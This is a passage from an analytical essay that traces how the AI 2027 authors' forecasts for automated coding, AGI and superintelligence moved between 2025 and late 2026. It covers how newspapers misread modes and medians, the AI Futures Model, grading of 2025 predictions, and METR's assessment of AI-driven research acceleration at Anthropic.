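| November 2025 | "Around 2030" | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |

The project plotted estimates given only as a year at the middle of that year, so 2028 became 2028.5. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028.5 to 2030.95, and Lifland's moved three and a half years, from 2031.5 to 2035.0. Because the April estimates were whole years, the true shift could be from two to three years for Kokotajlo and from three to four for Lifland.

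The wait until each man's median date also grew between April 2025 and January 2026, from three and a quarter years to almost five for Kokotajlo and from just over six years to nine for Lifland. The passing of time explains little of the increase, because neither man can have given AGI much chance of arriving in 2025.

Many other people changed their minds in the same months. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that expectations of imminent AGI "swept the AI world" after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In the second half of 2025, forecasts moved back to dates even later than those people had given before these models existed. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Wiblin wondered whether the change came from research results or just from "vibes and mood".

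The two forecasters fit his account only partly. Kokotajlo was already moving to a later date in February 2025, when short timelines were in fashion. Lifland's 2035 estimate only returned to the figure he had given in mid-2024, before o1. But both moved to later dates in the second half of 2025, as the people around them did, and Lifland had already suspected that his colleagues' views influenced his own.

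Kokotajlo's August estimate came the day after he discussed timelines with Greenblatt. He said he agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's argument but had somewhat different numbers. Greenblatt estimated that in October the world was about four months behind the AI 2027 scenario. That lag is much smaller than the change in Kokotajlo's median, so most of the change must come from what he expected to happen later. This is reasonable if AI speeds up AI research, because a slow start then delays every later step.

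In November, a new coding model's time horizon, as measured by METR, fell below the curve on the AI 2027 website. Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave his estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

The result was better evidence against the story than against the forecasting model, because the model had not produced the curve. But Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited earlier results on the curve as support for the forecast, so they had to accept a result below the curve as evidence against the forecast.

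### The argument about the name

Kokotajlo's post in November started an argument about what the project had claimed. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, complained that the title had obscured the nuance, and Gary Marcus raised the question of rebranding. Kokotajlo had written in the post that the authors' timelines were "longer than 2027 when we published" and were now a bit longer still. He could also point to the first footnote on the scenario's front page and to interviews in which he had given a later date.

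All this was accurate, but it didn't answer Krishnan's complaint about emphasis, since a busy official could easily remember the title without ever having seen the footnote. Only a title without a year would have fixed the problem for good. If the authors had named the project after Kokotajlo's median, they would have called it AI 2028 in April, and that name would have been out of date by August.

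Marcus wrote in his newsletter post *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". He reminded readers that he had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, and that he had thought such material was marketing that helped OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. He also complained that popular podcasts had promoted AI 2027 and refused to let him reply.

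He claimed that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. This was only just true, since a median in the middle of 2030 means slightly less than even odds by the end of 2029 and slightly better than even odds by the end of 2030. In August, Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2029, which meant exactly even odds of AGI by then.

Marcus then wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's estimate does not support a statement this strong, because a forecaster with a median in 2030 and a lot of uncertainty can still think there is a substantial chance of AGI before the term ends in January 2029. Marcus also treated a forecaster's change of mind as proof that the original forecast had no basis, although forecasters who never revised their estimates would deserve less trust.

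Marcus's most serious charge was that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on AI around this idea. There is little evidence for that. The Manhattan Project recommendation in 2024 gave no year for AGI, and Vance still expected gradual change after reading the scenario. Marcus offered only his impression that the White House took its cues from podcasts. He was more justified in saying that governments and investors should check the basis for a date before acting on it.

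On 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added the note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They put it in the main text rather than a footnote and linked the words "somewhat longer" to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms.

The note clarified what 2027 had meant but gave no numbers. Its phrase "somewhat longer" covered both Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031. Six weeks later, several journalists needed to know how much later than 2027 the medians were, which they could not learn from the note.

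### What the AI Futures Model simulates

At the end of December 2025, AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, which replaced the one behind AI 2027. The old model estimated only when a superhuman coder would arrive, and a separate supplement covered what happened next. The new model covers the whole period from the present to superintelligence in a single simulation.

It starts with projections of an AI company's computing power and human research staff, then calculates how quickly these improve the software. More hardware and better software increase effective compute, which lets AI systems complete longer tasks. As the systems take over more of the coding, they speed up the research that improves them, until they reach the automated coder milestone.

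The simulation then models research taste. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same computing power, but each new idea takes more research to find than the last. Progress accelerates if taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, and otherwise slows down. Whether a run produces an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the inputs.

The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Suppose the remaining research would take eight years without AI. It would take four years if AI doubled the average pace, but almost six and a half if AI raised the pace by only 25%.

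This was also where titotal had found the bug that made the old model overstate how much AI would speed up research. Such repairs changed the medians from full simulations with Lifland's inputs.

| Model | Milestone | Median with Lifland's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, first method, as published in April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same method after Lifland's revision and the bug fix | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
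| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 |

More than two of the roughly three years between the first date and the last came from correcting the old model. The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so using the same milestone for both would show a somewhat larger gap between the second and third rows. Even so, much of the "delay" that newspapers reported in January came from fixing mistakes in a calculation made the previous spring, rather than from news about AI.

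Lifland moved his AGI median from 2033 to 2035 in November, before anyone outside could use the model, based on its intermediate results. When the finished version came out, his own median was January 2035, slightly earlier than the midpoint of 2035 but too close to count as a change.

Lifland expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, and a TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the second stage too slow because it left out AI that automates hardware research and the wider economy.

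| | Model, with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| TED-AI | Mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Time between the two medians | Over five years | About two and a half years |

Lifland expected AI to take over coding later than his model predicted, and progress to be faster after that. For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, the speed of that progress matters at least as much as when it starts, because it determines how long people would have to react. AI Futures Project made the same point in January, and noted that the speed gets far less attention than the start date.

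When the model's website loaded, it displayed a forecast in which superintelligence arrived in 2034. The developers had produced this forecast by setting every input to Lifland's median and running the model once. They explained in the top left corner that these were Lifland's settings.

### Where the newspapers got seven years

On 6 January 2026, The Guardian published "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", about Kokotajlo. According to HotNews.ro's Romanian version, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), he and his team had predicted that AI would achieve fully autonomous coding in 2027. They now expected this in the early 2030s and set 2034 as their new horizon for superintelligence.

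A reader would naturally conclude that Kokotajlo had changed his forecast from 2027 to 2034. But the two years differ in three ways:

- 2027 was a mode, while 2034 came from one run of a model with every input at its median.
- 2027 was the year Kokotajlo chose for the story, while 2034 depended on Lifland's inputs.
- The article attached 2027 to automated coding, while 2034 was for superintelligence.

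The table compares the apparent delay with the changes that the authors recorded.

| Comparison | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspapers' figures | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028.5 | 2030.95 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031.5 | 2035.0 | 3.5 years |

The newspapers' method of comparing the year in the title with a forecaster's median would have shown a delay on the day AI 2027 came out, before anyone had changed his mind. The gap would have been more than four years for Lifland's median and, counting from the start of 2027, about a year and a half for Kokotajlo's.

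The model's median for superintelligence wasn't 2034 either. Lifland's adjustment implies that the full simulation, with his inputs, had a median of about mid-2036 for a TED-AI. Superintelligence is a higher threshold, so its median can't be earlier than that. The website's date was therefore roughly two years too early to represent the simulation it came from, and more than three years later than Kokotajlo's own median for AGI.

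The story was right about the direction of the change, since both authors had moved their dates later and Kokotajlo had said so in public. A headline reporting a delay of two or three years for AGI would have been accurate, and could have appeared in August.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more accurate than most. It correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that his timelines had been longer from the start. It then reported that the new modelling predicted "about a three-year delay", which matches the gap between the two models for automated coding, but in the same sentence gave the new date as 2034 rather than 2030. A careful reader could have noticed the discrepancy, but the article didn't include enough information to explain it.

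The same article's headline combined a "doom timeline" with a warning from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford who disagreed with the timeline. Barez said that AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds if nobody learns to make it safe, but he thought it was hard to put any date on this. The headline gave the impression that he had warned about a particular year.

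Several outlets also treated the lack of an extinction date in the new forecast as a change. In *「超級智慧」摧毀人類?*, 管 (2026) wrote in Taiwan's Liberty Times that the team was no longer guessing when AI might destroy humanity. But the models behind AI 2027 had never estimated such a date. It came from one of the story's two endings, and the new publication contained a model but no story.

### How the story spread

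The Taiwanese report appeared on the same day as the Guardian's. It opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted AI capable of destroying humanity as early as 2027 and had now put off his "AI doomsday". It also explained that the team had called 2027 only the most likely year and that some of its members expected a longer wait. The translation kept this qualification but placed it after a simpler headline and opening.

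HotNews.ro likewise kept a warning that the scenario was one possibility among others. Apparently by accident, it changed the date by which the AI might wipe out humanity from the mid-2030s, as given in English versions of the story, to the middle of 2030. The new date is closer to the one in the scenario.

In the United States, the trade publication eWeek left the forecast out of its headline. The next day, its article *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented the revision as a "doomsayer" rethinking when humanity would end. This makes the change sound like a postponed event, when Kokotajlo had only changed his estimate of a date nobody knows. Even if AI had slowed down a little, that would not make it any less dangerous when it arrived.

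The articles also mixed different reasons for expecting a delay. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. That unevenness bears directly on when AI could automate research. He added that "enormous inertia" in the real world would delay the complete transformation of society, a separate question. A company could build a TED-AI in 2030, and most offices might still take years to start using it. AI Futures Project's dates refer to when the TED-AI is built.

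Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term AGI had made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but meant less now that they were already fairly general. His point applied to the Guardian's own article, which moved between automated coding, superintelligence and human extinction as if one date could apply to all three.

### The authors' correction

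AI Futures Project replied later in January with the post that lists its past estimates. The post named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and its list of errors also included the Washington Post.

| Outlet | Implied the authors had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old mode with a new run on median inputs | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
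| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | | |

According to the project, the Washington Post also compared the old mode with the new median from Kokotajlo's post on X. This mistake is smaller but easier to make. The comparison gives a delay of about three years, from 2027 to 2030, but his median had moved by about two years at that point.

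The authors accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison with the old mode wrong "but tricky", since "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". To compare like with like in January 2026, a journalist needed either the old medians, which were in a footnote, a box and a research supplement, or the new mode, which was also hard to find. The two easiest years to find, in the title and on the new website, were not comparable.

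They were less to blame for the third error, because the website did say whose settings it used, but they still changed the default to Kokotajlo's. This should stop readers from attributing Lifland's dates to him. However, Kokotajlo expected AGI about four years earlier than Lifland, so returning visitors might see much earlier dates and think the project had revised its forecast again.

The post also said that the authors still believed, as they had in April 2025, that someone would eventually build AGI and superintelligence, that it might happen soon, and that they could not confidently name a year. A median of December 2030 is less than five years away, which most people would call soon, but a reader of the January headlines could easily have thought that the authors no longer believed AGI might arrive soon.

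One reader of the correction suggested that the authors adopt "words of estimative probability", a fixed vocabulary in which each term for likelihood stands for a set range of odds. This would have been useful in the original scenario, where "best guess" and "we predict" had no numbers attached. It would not have prevented the mistake in January, because the journalists had numbers and compared the wrong ones. To avoid it, they needed each figure to be labeled with its forecaster, milestone and statistic.

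Even Lifland and his co-authors sometimes leave open whether a date is their median or their mode. In an August 2026 interview with AXRP about the scenario, Lifland said the team had tried to write what it thought was most likely, and that for timelines "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". The difference between the two accounts for much of the gap between the delay that newspapers reported and the actual delay.

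The correction spread less widely than the error. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, an article on a small AI news site, that Kokotajlo had revised "his median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034 that January. By specifying the median, Voss made the claim more precise than the Guardian's and plainly false. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 until early 2025, and the authors' record never puts it at 2034. Voss also attributed the revision to practical limits on scaling and slow development in the real world, but the only reason Kokotajlo had given in his November post was that events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

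## The estimates move earlier again, February to August 2026

Five weeks after the newspapers reported a delay, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that progress on the predictions they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The pace is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the story. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after six months, so on this measure the pace was about a third.

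AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems fix real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Computing power mostly grew as predicted, though the authors guessed that no company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

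The grade for time horizons depends on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve that had appeared on the forecast's website.

AI Futures Project also gave AI's speed-up of research a low grade, mainly because it had decided that its starting figure, for early 2025, was too high. It had written the scenario before METR published its finding that AI tools could slow programmers down. It told a reader that its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for early 2025.

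### Turning the grades into dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded fifteen predictions, seven of them about computing power. A simple average gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred to group the predictions into categories and average those, which gave 58% to 66%. They explained in a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that they were mostly unsure how capable an AI a given amount of computing power would produce, so they didn't want computing power to dominate the result. That is a good reason, but the choice still moves the implied dates by several months.

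In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives new dates.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average by category, February | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Average of the individual predictions, February | August 2027 | December 2028 |
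| 84% | Median of the individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors then adjusted the dates because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. They set up the AI Futures Model to reproduce the dates for a 65% pace without this slowdown, then put the slowdown back in. This moved the explosion to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The method assumes that the rest of the story will run late by the same proportion as 2025 did. But the 2025 part of the story covers unreliable agents doing tasks such as ordering burritos, so progress that year is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve once it does the research. The authors observed that real AI systems helped a good deal with coding but much less with other research. They also doubted that, even at the end of 2026, they could be highly confident about whether the intelligence explosion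 would begin in 2027.

Epoch AI, working with AI Futures Project and a group called the AI Digest, analysed predictions that 421 other people had made for 2025. The respondents too overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion, about half the true figure. Half of the respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and they did about as well overall as those who expected this later. Good predictions for 2025 are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about 2027.

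The estimate of the pace rose during the year. A note added to the February post in July put it at about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench result had been poor. Some of the increase may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

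Two of the predictions that failed in the August grading had little to do with technology. China had not brought its AI companies together in a national project, as it does in the story in mid-2026, and a poll showed no rise in the share of Americans who named AI as the country's most important problem. The authors called their prediction about public concern their biggest error. One of them later agreed that public concern perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace at all, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it.

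### The April revision

On 2 April the AI Futures Project published new forecasts under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for a TED-AI earlier, by about a year and a half.

Two of the listed causes were new data. METR had released a revised set of tests, and AI Futures Project had added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The third cause, which also involved judgement, was a shorter assumed doubling time for time horizons. Both men had used 5.5 months in their previous forecast, but Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. They changed it partly because METR's new tests showed a faster trend and the latest models had kept up with it, and partly because they had looked again at the older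 results.

The last cause affected only Kokotajlo's estimate. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year projects 80% of the time, and he cut this to one-year projects because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had no measurement that supported choosing one year rather than two.

A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. If AI can already complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time and its horizon doubles at a steady rate, it needs about 12.6 doublings to reach three years and 11 to reach one, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

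| Required horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 44 months |

The faster trend brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by only 6. Both effects would be smaller if the doublings sped up, as they do in many runs of the authors' model. Lifland's median also moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, even without the cut to one year. Most of the April revision therefore seems to have come from the faster trend.

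Kokotajlo may have counted Claude Opus 4.6 twice in making this cut, because its score made the trend steeper and his impression of it also lowered the bar. But the score and the impression can contain different information. A test measures how long a task the model can complete, and someone who works with the model may learn that tasks of that length are more useful than he had thought.

AI Futures Project also cited supporting evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies whom the group respected also still expected automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave their views some weight, though only a little, because it would have had good reason to doubt that an automated coder would arrive by 2029 if nobody at the companies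 had expected one by then.

### An estimate that fits on one line

The time-horizon method still depended on a guess about the length of task an automated coder must handle. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred the uplift method and published a simple version that anyone can work out by hand.

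An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. It assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. The number of months until the automated coder is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

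The same calculation also predicts that uplift will reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028. If someone could measure uplift well, the forecast could be properly tested for the first time within five months.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
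| Uplift is only 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 4.25 | June 2029 |
| The automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5 | September 2028 |

The method's main advantage is that people can disagree quite strongly about what an automated coder must do and still get similar dates. The last row uses the full AI Futures Model's median required uplift of 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by only four months.

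Kokotajlo's uplift figure of 2 is a compromise between widely differing estimates. METR had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' answers to an internal survey in April 2026 averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

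The doubling time has weaker support. In seven months, the average answer in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4. The part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12, so it doubled about every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were by then using, was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed that progress was slower.

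The paper argued that employees who always exaggerate by the same amount would not distort the trend. This is true if everyone overstates the added part by a constant factor, because the factor cancels out. But the calculation is very sensitive to the first survey. If the true uplift then had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the added part would have grown sixfold instead of twelvefold, and the unadjusted doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of 2. An error of this size is plausible, since the authors had already had to revise their estimate of uplift in early 2025.

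Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the methods are not independent. Each method supplies one part of a larger model whose other parts stay the same, and the same people chose the inputs. They acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his own inputs for the uplift method.

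### Three forecasts from the same evidence

As of 16 August 2026, these were the authors' all-things-considered forecasts for the automated coder. Brendan Halstead, who had helped build the model, published his own forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | About 3 years |
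| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | About 43 years |

Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now in 2027, but his median for a TED-AI was still later. The simple uplift model had given him May 2028. The full model gave an earlier date because it allows uplift to grow faster as AI approaches full automation. He then took off one more month because of the grading, which suggested mid-2027 at a 75% pace.

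Lifland gave a little over even odds that the automated coder would exist by April 2030, while Kokotajlo gave 90%. If it hasn't arrived by then, Kokotajlo will have made a serious mistake, but Lifland will have little reason to change his mind. The AI 2027 team therefore has no single forecast. When someone pointed out that two years of shared evidence had not brought the two men's forecasts closer together, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

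Much of the difference comes from how far each man trusted the model. Lifland again set his forecast later than the model's, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead also thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he reduced to 60%. Kokotajlo was slightly more confident than the model because the methods agreed.

The August dates also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the authors had not stated clearly before. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but in practice only some did. Comparing the August dates with earlier ones may therefore slightly exaggerate how much the authors changed their minds about the technology.

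### Another year in a title

Between the two updates, on 9 July, the AI Futures Project published another scenario with a year in its name, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The project called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

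So 2040 is the date the authors would like governments to aim for, rather than a mode or a median. They would presumably think superintelligence unlikely to arrive in that particular year. On the scenario's website, AI Futures Project gave its own forecast that companies would probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. That range, 2027 to 2036, ends four years before the date in the title.

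The 2030 date was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo thought superintelligence would probably arrive sooner, but he told Lawfare in August that the team wanted its scenarios to use different default years because it was uncertain about timelines. AI 2027 had used its lead author's most likely year. The new scenario used its lead author's median for the date without a deal, and its cover showed a third kind of date.

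Readers could have mistaken the project's new work for another prediction, but most of the coverage avoided this confusion. Axios reported a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 and called it a "prescription". Semafor contrasted the group's "gloomy prediction" of the year before with what it was now "advocating". In Hungary, Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reported the group's explanation that such documents are strategic scenarios and not prophecies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander wrote that the new work "isn't another prediction". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) opened their summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview with the same point.

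This distinction was easier to report than the one between a mode and a median, because a journalist can explain a plan to delay something in one sentence without statistics. The explanation also appeared in the announcement instead of a footnote, and Kokotajlo gave interviews to Axios and Semafor. The website was less consistent, since its short description for search engines and social media calls the scenario "a detailed forecast and recommendation".

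Some readers still took 2040 as a forecast. In *The Good News*, Twyman wrote that "the shining moment in the distance was not 2027 but 2040". He had read AI 2027 with dread, then felt better when he heard that its authors were moving their dates to after 2030. He thought the new title continued that trend, but by then the authors' forecasts had been moving earlier for months. He understood that the new scenario's good future depends on wise choices by governments, but he missed that the delay depends on them too.

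### How the press covered each change

Twyman's impression is understandable, because the January delay had made a vivid story. The Croatian news site tportal ran the headline *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("AI apocalypse postponed?"), which added that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027. In Romania, Antena 3 ran *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Both outlets were following the Guardian and repeated its 2034 date.

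In July tportal covered Kokotajlo again in *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* ("Author of the ominous 'AI 2027' scenario now has a plan to 'save humanity'"). The article correctly presented 2040 as a target, the date to which he wanted to delay the most powerful AI. Six months earlier, the outlet had confused a forecast with a deadline for the apocalypse.

Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about two years earlier. This shift was almost as large as the earlier delay of about two and a half years in his AGI median, though the two don't simply cancel out because the milestones differ. A newspaper that considered the delay important had nearly as much reason to report the move to earlier dates. Axios wrote about the group in July, three months after the April update, and did not mention that its forecasts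 had moved.

The earlier dates were harder to turn into a headline. In January, a mistaken comparison had given reporters a seven-year delay. In April they had only a change from late 2029 to mid-2028, for a milestone with an unfamiliar name. The date given in August, November 2027, matched the title, so there was no contrast to report. The authors also opened that update by writing that their timelines "haven't changed much", though Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in April.

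## The November 2026 forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027

The August forecasts relied mostly on public test results and on employees' guesses about their own productivity. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment, made inside Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In an AI Futures Project update five days later, every author forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

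### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and records of how employees used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

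In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a lot. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to extracts in thezvi. METR had kept the right to disclose that the report was redacted, and it told readers that Anthropic had cut a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Any clear acceleration was unexpected, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team, but most of the project's staff accepted a figure of about two.

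The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The forecast depends heavily on a few recent models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. It gave 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 by adding the newest models. Estimates would rise like this if progress were speeding up, but also if the series happened to end with one or two unusually good models.

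Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that is catching up will accelerate even if the leading edge of the field does not, so the 1.4 deserves more attention than it got.

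### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% does not apply to the whole year.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little thought into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In interviews,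 staff said AI mostly helped human researchers and seldom contributed on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offered a different explanation, which Naam cites in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's statement about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Their analysis doesn't establish AI's share, but it gives a reason to doubt that it is as high as 80%.

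Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence they would need. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz inferred in thezvi that the full case was stronger than the published one. But METR had called the missing evidence informative, which doesn't mean that all of it pointed to faster progress.

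Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and other developers could learn from them how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish a report in the following weeks with its own analysis and its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

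Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and evidence of rapid progress might please investors. But METR also made its own assessment of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

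METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Every forecast that extends the trend through 2027 depends on METR being right about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's view.

### From METR's estimate to "5 months ahead"

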